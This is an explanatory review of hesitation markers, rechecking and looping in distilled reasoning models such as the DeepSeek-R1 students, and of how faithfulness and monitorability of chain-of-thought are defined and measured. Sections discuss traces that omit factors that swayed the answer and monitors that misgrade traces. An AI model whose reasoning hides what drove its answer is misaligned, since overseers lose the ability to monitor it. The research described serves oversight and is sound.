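# Self-correction and hedging loops in the reasoning traces of distilled models, and whether the traces reflect the computation behind the answers

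## What a reasoning trace is, how distillation copies it, and what "faithful" means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. This working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it can run to thousands of words on a competition mathematics problem. Much of it reads like a person thinking aloud. The text gives a result, then "Wait", then a check of the result, sometimes followed by a retraction, a repeat of the sequence, or both.

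Developers also train other, usually smaller, models to imitate such traces. This is called distillation. The model that writes the original traces is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student, or distilled model. Distilled models express a lot of hesitation in their traces, and some repeat a check until they reach the length limit. Whether "Wait" is a sign of doubt, as readers naturally assume, depends on how the model comes to write it and on what "faithful" means.

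### Tokens and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a series of states, each made up of the question and everything the model has written so far. From each state, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one and adds it to the text, which forms the next state. The model stops when it produces an end token or reaches a length limit.

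The model cannot erase what it has written, so it can only correct a wrong result by adding more text. In English, a mid-paragraph correction usually starts with "Wait" or "Actually". These words, along with others such as "hmm" and "maybe", are doubt markers.

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. If the model gives token *i* the score z_i, its probability at temperature T is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens *j*. For example, if the only two candidates are "So" at 70% and "Wait" at 30% when T is 1, lowering T to 0.6 changes their probabilities to about 80% and 20%. At a temperature of zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, which here is "So".

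Sampling temperature affects how often a model expresses hesitation, so a count of doubt markers means little without the temperature. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted "wait" in the output of a version of the open model OLMo-3 and found roughly 12 occurrences per 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, but 76.5 at temperature 0.6.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

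The distilled models in most of this research descend from R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made it. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. They chose problems with answers that a program can check, such as a number in mathematics or code that must pass tests. The program scored only whether the answer was correct and the response followed the required format, not the reasoning. They called the resulting model R1-Zero.

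For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. The algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and ignoring the format reward, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score, so a "Wait" in a right attempt gets the same score as the algebra around it, whether or not the recheck helped. Training can reinforce useful habits more than useless ones only over many questions.

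During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew steadily longer. At one point, while solving an equation with nested square roots, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. Guo and colleagues presented this as a sign that the model had developed rechecking by itself. Their counts of ten reflective words rose five- to seven-fold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

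That account needs some qualification, because the spikes come near step 8,200, when the team doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. More important, Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics questions and found "Aha" and "wait" in its answers before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but the reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. They also traced some of the growth in length to an arithmetical bias in GRPO. As they write the objective, the algorithm divides an attempt's score by its length, so training penalizes each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is long. The −0.58 above, for example, weighs ten times less on each token of a 10,000-token failure than on each token of a 1,000-token one.

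Kou and colleagues' study provides the broadest evidence on where the word "wait" comes from, following it through 120 models and training checkpoints. In 18 cases, a developer had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that did not use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% on a standard mathematics test while writing "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Where the base model already used the word, two published training recipes multiplied its frequency. The same seems to have happened with R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues report that the web pages in its base model's training data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

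### How the students got their "Wait"

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team built R1 in further stages. They collected R1-Zero traces with correct answers, had human annotators rewrite some in a conversational first-person style, and gave these to a language model as examples for rewriting more. They chose this style largely to improve the product, because users find a trace more engaging when it reads like someone's own thoughts. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or no pronoun, whereas R1 writes "I". Guo and colleagues warn that this voice may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid patterns mostly reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". The hesitation in R1's traces therefore sounds human partly by design.

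DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 samples for distillation. About 600,000 were reasoning traces from a checkpoint of R1 partway through its training; the team generated several answers per question and kept only the correct ones. The rest covered writing, translation and similar tasks. The team used this set to train six existing open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The resulting models have names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

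The students were trained by supervised fine-tuning. At each position in a teacher's trace, the student computes probabilities for the next token, and training adjusts the student to make the token the teacher wrote more probable. DeepSeek went through the data two or three times and used no reinforcement learning on the students, so they made no attempts of their own and received no reward. They learned in what kind of text, and at what point in it, a teacher writes "Wait", without discovering for themselves that rechecking helps.

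Two of the training samples that Guo and colleagues print show the kind of self-checking that distilled models could copy. In the trace for a competition problem whose answer is 12, the derivation of a formula is followed by a comment that it seems too simple and a second list of the steps, but the formula stays the same. The other trace, for a short Python class that stores words and definitions, contains three sentences that begin with "Wait", about capital letters, quotation marks and empty entries, and none of them changes the code.

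Measurements before and after training are consistent with this history. Kou and colleagues report that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B writes "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, while its base model writes it fewer than 0.01 times. Developers fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that did not use the word, and 13 of them began using it. The wording also varies with the training data. NVIDIA's distilled model OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B hardly writes "wait" but starts many sentences with "but" or "perhaps". *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that, on competition problems, a distilled model often used "wait" and "maybe", while a model trained only with reinforcement learning almost never did. These comparisons between training stages do not show which examples led the models to use the word.

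Kou and colleagues also trained a model to have the habit on purpose. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with "Wait", and it began to write the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear once in three million tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6% over the same steps, so this small model did not need the copied "Wait" to earn the reward.

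At least some of what a student copies from its teacher is useful. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solves 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems, against 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. But the benefit depends on the task. *ReJump* (2025) found more exploration, verification and overthinking in distilled models than in their bases. This combination helped on a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations, but could hurt on a test that mainly rewards correct steps. Small students can also keep producing reflective text after it has stopped adding anything. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes students that repeat themselves and re-reflect without ever giving an answer, and students in general loop more than their teachers.

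### A constructed trace

The trace below is invented for illustration. The question is how many whole numbers from 10 to 50 are multiples of 4.

| Constructed trace | What the passage is |
|---|---|
| The first multiple of 4 in the range is 12, and the last is probably 48. | A hedge: "probably" expresses uncertainty about a step |
| (48 − 12) / 4 = 9, so there are 9. | The first candidate answer |
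| Wait, that counts the gaps between the multiples. There is one more multiple than there are gaps, so it should be 10. | A retraction: the candidate changes from 9 to 10 |
| Let me check by listing them: 12, 16, 20, 24, 28, 32, 36, 40, 44, 48. That makes 10. | A confirmatory reflection: the check leaves the candidate as it was |
| But wait, does the range include 10? It is not a multiple of 4, so the answer is still 10. But wait, does the range include 50? It is not a multiple of 4, so the answer is still 10. But wait, does the range include 10? … | A loop: repetition without progress |

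A reflection is any stretch that rechecks or reconsiders a candidate answer after one has appeared, so the retraction also counts. "Wait" opens both the most useful line in the trace and the most useless one, so a count of doubt markers cannot distinguish them. A count can also miss corrections. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites a replication of R1-style training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never wrote in the "Wait, wait" style.

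### Three meanings of "faithful"

A faithful trace correctly represents the process that produced the answer. Researchers test for this in at least three ways, and the constructed trace could pass one test and fail another.

A trace can be called faithful if the final answer depends on its written steps. To test this, an experimenter might change "it should be 10" to "it should be 11" and let the model continue. If the final answer changes to match, it depended on that step. If the model still answers 10, the step is decorative, meaning that changing it hardly affects the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased steps in Anthropic's Claude models. How much the answer depended on the trace varied substantially from task to task.

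*The trace names the factors that mattered.* Suppose the question had come with a note saying a professor believes the answer is 10, and the model would have answered 9 without the note. The trace above would be misleading because it leaves out the note, even though its arithmetic is correct. Young uses "faithful" in this sense, and experiments with planted hints test for it.

*The written confidence matches the internal confidence.* Verbalised uncertainty is doubt that a model writes about its own reasoning, such as "probably 48" in the trace. In this third sense, it is faithful when it rises and falls with internal measures of the model's confidence. One measure is forced answering, which means stopping the model at that point, making it answer at once, and repeating this many times. Another uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read information such as the coming answer from the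 model's internal activations. If 99 of 100 forced answers agree, or the probe already predicts the answer with certainty, then "probably" overstates the doubt.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A model might rely on every written step and still omit the professor's note, or it might mention the note and fill the rest of the trace with hesitation that reflects nothing in its computation. Young cites Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that faithfulness has several valid definitions, and Parcalabescu and Frank's finding that different measures disagree on the same data.

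Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set a stricter standard for a single step. The model's activations must encode the step's content, and that encoding must help cause the output. They show why finding the encoding is not enough. While a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reread its own analyses of computer code, probes on its activations could predict whether an analysis identified a vulnerability. But a classifier given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have just detected what the model had read.

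### Monitorability

A trace that is not faithful in any of these senses can still be monitorable, meaning that an observer can use it to predict or detect what matters about the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues define monitorability relative to a particular class of monitor, which must beat a simple baseline on cases it has not seen. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses evaluations in which a separate model reads the trace without the final answer and tries to predict a property of the behaviour, such as whether some outside influence affected the response. Some of the scores are the geometric mean of the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of harmless cases it does not flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

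Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a trace can expose misbehaviour even if it is incomplete. They give two reasons why a trace might be informative. On hard tasks, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down intermediate results. On easier tasks, it may merely tend to write them down, which is much less reliable for an observer because the tendency can change.

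Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee that a monitor succeeds. Li and colleagues studied a model's analyses of code and erased the internal direction linked to identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they erased random directions. This is modest causal evidence that the stated step matters. Yet a jury of three language models graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, even though it saw the code, the trace, the answer and the reference answer. Always choosing the most common grade would have been correct 53% of the time.

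Even if a model copied "Wait" from its training data, the word may still appear more often after mistakes, which would make it useful evidence of them. Kou and colleagues tested this by giving OLMo-3 the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recording whether "wait" followed within two sentences. In the base model, it followed 47.1% of the faulty openings and 19.9% of the correct ones. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word is still weak evidence of a mistake when errors are rare. If one step in twenty were wrong, the later figures would imply that about 13% of these "waits" followed a mistake. The test compares written doubt with actual error, not with the model's internal confidence, and OLMo-3 is not an R1 student.

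### What a written "Wait" might be

A "Wait" in a distilled model's trace has three possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once. It may reflect real doubt, in the limited sense that the model's internal measures of confidence are low or have just shifted. It may be a copied habit that appears where a teacher's text would have had it. Or it may create a useful pause. Korbak and colleagues explain that in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes through the layers in one direction, and a late result can return to the early layers only as written text. Each further token therefore adds a round of computation, and writing "Wait" makes the model more likely to check its work next. That could help even if nothing inside the model resembled doubt when it wrote the word.

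We know from the R1 students' history where their habit of hedging and self-correction came from, but to find out what it does, researchers need access that they rarely have to commercial systems. The R1 students' weights are free to download, so anyone can read the raw trace, set the temperature, cut the text off or edit it in the middle, record activations, and run the same question through the base model the student was trained from. *Understanding Aha Moments*, for example, paired R1 students of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary instruction-following versions of the same Qwen and Llama models.

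Many commercial services show a summary in place of the raw trace. Li and colleagues point out that a provider's summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. They did not measure this risk, but it is enough to rule out counting doubt markers in summaries, because the summariser may have removed a "Wait" that was in the raw trace. Hidden traces also limit which models developers can use for comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash as the comparison model in its monitorability tests, in part because that model exposes its full chain of thought.

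## Counts of hesitation: how often models recheck and how often they change their answer

The simplest way to study hesitation is to collect many traces and count the signs of it, without changing the model or its text. Counts can show how often rechecking changes an answer and whether traces with wrong answers contain more doubt than those with right ones, but not what would have happened without the doubt. Researchers have counted different things, including restated answers, needless checks, changes of method and single words, so figures of 90% in one study and 6% in another don't necessarily conflict.

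### How often a recheck changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics problems from five test sets to eight reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and collected 3,427 traces from each model. The easiest set was MATH-500, which has 500 problems. The best models solve more than 95% of them. The hardest sets were the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

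They numbered the lines of every trace and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, list each line that contained a candidate answer, meaning either an answer or a value one trivial step away from it. For example, if the problem asks for the last three digits of N, the line "N = 123456" gives the candidate 456. The extracting model only needs to recognise what an answer would look like, without solving the problem.

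Kang and colleagues treat the text between one candidate answer and the next as a reflection. Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and in most cases fewer than 2% were corrective, meaning that they changed a wrong answer to a right one. The rest changed a right answer to a wrong one or replaced one wrong answer with another.

Four human annotators accepted 94% of the 426 extracted candidates they reviewed. False finds are therefore unlikely, but this review does not test for candidates that the extractor missed. A bigger problem is that the extractor was instructed to record every presentation of an answer, even a plain restatement. A trace that ends "so it is 10. Therefore, the answer is 10" is counted as containing a confirmatory reflection, although the model checked nothing. In the constructed trace about multiples of 4, the step from 9 to 10 would count as one corrective reflection,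 and each turn of the loop would add a confirmatory one. An unknown share of the 90% is repetition of this kind.

The percentage also depends on how often the model's first candidate was right, because a right answer can only be confirmed or changed to a wrong one. Comparing the accuracy of the first candidate with that of the final answer is more informative. Averaged over the five test sets, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 61.5% of the time at its first candidate and 64.4% at the end. R1-Distill-Llama-8B went from 62.3% to 65.1%, and all eight models gained between 1.4 and 3.5 points.

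These gains are small, but they matter on some problems. The Qwen student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 85.2% to 90.8%, so rechecking removed more than a third of its errors. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell slightly, from 53.3% to 52.1%. The extra text was fairly short for this model, at about 890 of 5,960 tokens. Mistral's Magistral-Small spent about 6,480 of its 15,940 tokens after the first candidate answer, for a gain of 3 points.

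An experiment on Qwen3-8B supports the comparison. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop the model's reasoning as soon as a candidate answer appeared. This cut token use by 30% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points the model gained after its first candidate when it ran to the end.

### Why train on rechecks that change nothing?

If most reflections don't change the answer, it is odd that student models do well after training on traces full of them. To investigate, Kang and colleagues cut teacher traces off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained a Qwen2.5 and a Llama 3.1 model on each resulting dataset. Every dataset had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest traces covered only about half as many problems as the one with the shortest.

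Students trained on Qwen3-8B traces with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher on average than students trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later rechecks for 0.3. With traces from R1, the gain was 3.8 points, with 1.15 from rechecks. Kang and colleagues suspect that a trace with several rechecks shows the student several routes to the same answer, which helps it find its own route the first time.

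They also tried to teach correction directly, by varying the share of training problems that had a trace in which a wrong answer became right. Whether none or all of the problems had such a trace, a wrong candidate answer in the student's own output was followed by a right one only about 4% to 6% of the time. The students learned to recheck, but examples of successful correction did not make them better at correcting their answers.

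### Easy problems and hard ones

*First Try Matters* concludes that models reflect more on easier problems. Averaged over the eight models, a MATH-500 trace contains about 5.6 candidate answers and an AIME 2024 trace about 3.7. The table shows how widely these counts vary between models.

| Model | Candidates per trace, MATH-500 | Candidates per trace, AIME 2024 | Tokens after first candidate, MATH-500 | Tokens after first candidate, AIME 2024 |
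|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.47 | 3.50 | 444 | 1,116 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.52 | 3.84 | 1,024 | 1,256 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.94 | 4.27 | 2,345 | 3,676 |
| Magistral-Small | 9.32 | 3.85 | 5,936 | 6,424 |

Most models state more candidate answers on MATH-500 than on the harder AIME 2024, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B states more on AIME 2024. All eight models write more text after the first candidate on AIME 2024. Rechecking takes up a larger share of the trace on easy problems mainly because the rest of the trace is short. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share is about 25% on MATH-500 and 13% on AIME 2024.

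### Checking what is already correct

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, asked how much of a distilled model's checking is needless. They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at temperature zero on MATH-500, the school word problems of GSM8K, and GSM8K-Zero, a set of easily answered questions designed to expose needless calculation. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then sorted the traces into three classes. "Self-doubt" traces are unnecessarily long and contain repeated checks of something already correct. Other overthinking traces are too long but have no redundant checks, and the third class contains traces without overthinking.

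| Test set | Self-doubt | Other overthinking | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.9% | more than 74% | less than 20% |
| GSM8K-Zero | 13.5% | about 78% | about 8% |
| MATH-500 | 62% | more than 18% | less than 20% |

Peng and colleagues report the self-doubt shares and the total for overthinking, which was above 80% on every set and 92% on GSM8K-Zero. The other columns are calculated from these figures by subtraction. Repeated checking makes up less than half of the overthinking on the two easy sets and is the main form only on MATH-500, the hardest of the three.

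The classes depend on one language model's judgment of what is "unnecessarily long", and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this judge may misread traces. The label also relies partly on hindsight, because a check is redundant if the thing checked was right, and that becomes clear only after the model runs the check.

They attribute the repeated verification to excessive deference to the user. To reduce it, they told the model to look for missing information first and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible. Self-doubt on MATH-500 fell from 62% to 38.2%, and accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.6%, but self-doubt on GSM8K rose from 5.9% to 17.2%. The result gives little support to the deference explanation, because a request for brevity alone could have shortened the answers.

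In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the answer key instead of a judge's opinion. They split a trace into steps and divide the position of the first step that contains the correct answer by the total number of steps. A trace that first gives the correct answer in step 12 of 20 scores 0.6, and a trace that stops as soon as it has the answer scores 1. On MATH-500, more than half of the correct responses scored below 1 for each of three models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In one example, the model had the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. DeepScaleR, which is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with further reinforcement learning, did not do substantially better.

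A single closing line brings the score below 1, so "more than half" measures how common extra text is, not how much of it there is. The score also credits the model with an answer it may only have guessed.

Huang and colleagues go further and argue that the models "implicitly know" when to stop. Instead of sampling one token at a time, they extended several partial traces in parallel and kept those with the highest average log-probability per token. On 100 MATH-500 problems, this search raised the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 84% to 92% and cut the average response from 3,419 to 2,609 tokens. At the end of the traces it found, the marker that closes the reasoning usually ranked first among the possible next tokens. The model therefore assigns high probability to short, correct traces, but this doesn't show that it recognizes, midway through an ordinary trace, that the work is done.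 The comparison also used sampling at temperature 1, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding unlikely tokens.

### Why only 6% of traces change strategy

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) found a "reasoning shift" in about 6.31% of more than a million traces. This is the paper's main finding, and it looks surprising after the results above.

They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1. Every 50 training steps, they collected eight answers per problem at each of four temperatures. They trained and tested all the models on mathematics, and the smallest Qwen model also on cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle.

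A trace counted as shifted only if it contained a cue such as "wait" or "hold on" and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that the model then rejected an earlier idea, changed its method or resolved a contradiction. Hedges such as "maybe" did not count. The instructions to GPT-4o described shifts as rare, and unclear cases counted as no shift. On 20 test traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of human annotators 90% of the time, although the humans often disagreed with one another.

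Changes of strategy are a much narrower category than doubt markers such as "wait". In Peng and colleagues' experiment, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's MATH-500 responses averaged about 3,060 tokens. At the rate Kou and colleagues measured for this model, each response would contain around ten "waits". If nearly all of them introduce a check that doesn't change the answer, GPT-4o would find few changes of strategy in the same text.

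The models also differed in that none had been trained on R1's traces, and reinforcement learning alone rarely creates the habit of writing "wait". Mathematics answers were limited to 750 tokens, which left little space for reconsidering an answer.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did test R1 itself, and their detailed results show shifts in 4.7% to 5.2% of its MATH-500 traces. (Their main text gives a much lower range, 0% to 0.25%, for what appears to be the same test.) But R1 was right in only 53% to 56% of the traces without a shift, whereas a later version of R1 solved 98.4% of these problems in Kang and colleagues' study. The prompt, with its limit of 750 tokens, probably cut R1's usual reasoning short.

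The 6.31% figure combines tasks with different rates. By the paper's counts, about 70% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the small Qwen model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, the rate across the three trained models was about 3%.

A shift is still not an "aha moment" like the one DeepSeek described. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro say that such a moment occurs for a given problem at a given training checkpoint if three conditions hold:

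1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's chance of solving the problem was below a threshold δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of its traces with a shift was below a threshold δ₂.
3. At this checkpoint, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) is greater than a threshold δ₃.

The definition has three conditions: the model used to fail, it rarely changed course, and the traces in which it now changes course are right more often than its traces overall. Across all three tasks, 1.79% of samples met the definition. With eight answers per problem, one trace that is correct by chance can be enough to meet the third condition. In one of the printed examples, only one of the eight traces contained a shift and it was also the only correct one, which gives a "gain" of 87.5 points. Even with more traces, the third condition is a correlation, so it can't show that changing course produced the right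 answer.

### More doubt in wrong answers

Traces with a shift were usually less accurate. On mathematics, the small Qwen model was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of those without. Doubt markers were also more common in wrong answers. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) counted uses of ten markers, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in answers to four mathematics competitions. They had trained Qwen3-4B in two ways, both with guidance from a copy of the model that could see the solution. With one method, correct answers had 16.4 markers per 1,000 tokens and wrong ones had 20.3. With the other, the rates were 12.1 and 13.7.

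Wrong answers could contain more hesitation markers because hard problems produce both hesitation and errors, even if hesitation does not cause the errors. Suppose a model answers 100 easy and 100 hard problems, all at the same length, and gets 90 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones right. Whether its answer is right or wrong, it writes 10 markers per 1,000 tokens on every easy problem and 20 on every hard one. Its correct answers then average 11.8 markers per 1,000 tokens and its wrong answers 18.9, although hesitation has no effect on whether it gets any problem right. Arib and colleagues pooled the four competitions and did not adjust for difficulty, so difficulty could explain their figures.

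The figures also show that no single count of doubt markers can flag wrong answers across training methods, because correct answers under the first method contained more markers than wrong answers under the second. Arib and colleagues treat the markers as a feature of behaviour, not as a direct measure of internal uncertainty.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro did adjust for difficulty, by comparing answers to the same problem. The gap for the small Qwen model shrank from 18.4 points to about 8.3. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it shrank from 37.9 points to 8.3. So difficulty explains much of the difference, but not all of it. Huang and colleagues cite a similar comparison of length by Shrivastava and colleagues. They looked at AIME 2025 problems on which a model had produced both right and wrong answers, and in 72% of them the longer answer was more likely to be wrong.

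Even on a single problem, a model that makes an early mistake is more likely to reconsider later, as OLMo-3 was after inserted errors, and the mistake rather than the reconsidering may cause it to fail. To find out whether reconsidering itself does harm, researchers have to add or remove it and see what changes.

### Telling a model to reconsider

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tried one such change. They recorded a first answer, then queried the model again with the same settings and an extra sentence: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the small Qwen model's accuracy rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 wrong answers became right, and 23,500 right answers became wrong. On crosswords the gain was only 0.45 points.

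The 8.41-point figure is an average over all 320,000 pairs of mathematics answers, although the paper's introduction links it to high entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For one token it is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro averaged it over each response. In a larger sample, the fifth of first answers with the highest entropy gained 15.38 points on the second attempt, and the rest gained 5.82. Without the extra sentence, high entropy did not indicate that reconsidering would help. Unprompted shifts on mathematics were still associated with lower accuracy in high-entropy traces, though an average over a whole trace is a poor measure of the model's confidence at the moment it reconsiders.

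d'Aliberti and Ribeiro report no neutral version of the sentence for comparison. They tried three other wordings, but all of them suggested that the first attempt was wrong. Without the sentence, a model that starts afresh has an expected gain of zero. Its second answer comes from the same distribution as its first, so about as many answers should become wrong as become right, and any net gain would be due to the sentence. If the model can also see its first attempt, it has extra space to finish or repair work that ran into the 750-token limit, and a neutral instruction such as "continue" might achieve much of the same gain. The paper's description fits either set-up.

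Luck may also explain the larger gain at high entropy. Those first attempts were right only 19.7% of the time, and some were probably just unlucky. A fresh attempt would tend to return to the model's normal accuracy on the problem, with or without "Wait". When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro held the problem and the correctness of the first answer fixed, entropy had no clear relation to success on the second attempt at mathematics. A smaller test of the three other wordings, with the fully trained model, did find a strong relation. The low-entropy group is better evidence that the second query had an effect, because its accuracy rose, while luck alone would have lowered it slightly.

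The same procedure does not help every model. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics accuracy by 5.97 points but lowered Llama 3.1-8B's by 4.19. The Llama model corrected about 27,100 wrong answers but changed about 36,400 right answers to wrong ones.

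## Why distilled models repeat themselves: measurements and a toy graph task

Some distilled models keep rechecking an answer without changing it until they reach the length limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured how often reasoning models get stuck like this. They proposed that a student model returns to earlier steps too often because returning is easy to learn, while some steps in its teacher's reasoning are hard to learn. To test this, they trained small models to find paths through a graph, where every step is clearly either progress or a return.

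In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to repetitive text from language models, and in 2023 Huayang Li and colleagues linked it to repetition in the training data. The problem became less common as models and data improved, then returned with reasoning models.

### How often models loop

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if a 30-token sequence occurs in it at least 20 times. They gave nine reasoning models the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 and collected 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens.

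All nine models looped at low temperature, and less often as the temperature rose. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of its low-temperature responses and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a student of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, looped in 30%, and QwQ-32B in 4%. Ordinary instruction-following versions of the Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 models barely looped, even though 10 repeats were enough to count as a loop for them.

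Every model except Phi-4-reasoning looped more often on hard problems than on easy ones. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The 20 responses to each problem at temperature zero are nearly identical, so these percentages rest on fewer independent cases than the number of responses suggests.

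A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop exactly as often as the teacher. The gap between OpenThinker3-1.5B and QwQ-32B therefore has to come from errors in what the student learned. It does not show whether the student's small size or the training by imitation caused those errors, because the two models differ in both. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is as large as QwQ-32B and looped about nine times as often, so size can't be the whole explanation. (QwQ-32B is not its teacher, however, and the two learned from different data.)

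Size does affect how often models loop when the training data stay the same. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-centred models given supervised fine-tuning on almost the same mixture of examples, about half of which included reasoning traces. After this training, the model with 0.9 billion parameters looped in 31.1% of its responses and the one with 375 billion in 5.4%. All six looped more after fine-tuning than before. The criterion for a loop was looser than that of Pipis and colleagues, so these percentages can't be compared with theirs.

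### Two traces that never finish

Pipis and colleagues examined two traces that OpenThinker3-1.5B wrote at temperature zero. In the first problem, the letters A to L form six random pairs, and the letters of each pair are put in alphabetical order to make a word. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model correctly counted the possible pairings. It then repeatedly explained that a word consists of its two letters in order, restated the problem a few times, and turned to the pairs that include G. There it returned to the point about the two letters and repeated it until the trace ended. It never reached the idea needed to solve the problem, that no pair can consist of two letters from H to L.

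To see whether the problem or the student caused the looping, they cut the trace where the final loop began and let both models continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped and none of the teacher's did, although one of the teacher's two distinct solutions missed a case. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 whether each contained at least one of the insights needed. It found one in 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, the counts were 8 and 32. So the student could produce a needed insight, but was much less likely to do so than the teacher.

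The second problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The student correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in the even positions. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18, which is possible only if the last digit is 0. It noticed the contradiction and started again, but repeated the mistake several times. A count of repeated 30-token sequences would miss much of this loop, because the ideas recur in different words.

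The student eventually got out of this loop by making a different mistake. It began to list sets of three digits that add up to 17, found all three for its first case, and repeated two lines of the list until it ran out of tokens. It only needed to write down that there were three sets and go on to the next case.

Pipis and colleagues again let the teacher take over. Starting from the first contradiction, it repaired the error and solved the problem in all five greedy continuations. Starting from the final loop, it got stuck in all five, just like the student. The difference was the text it was continuing, which now contained several rounds of the same mistake and a list that had already begun to repeat. Errors in the student's training may start a loop, but once the repeated text builds up, even a model that would have avoided the loop can get stuck in it.

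### When the right step is hard to learn

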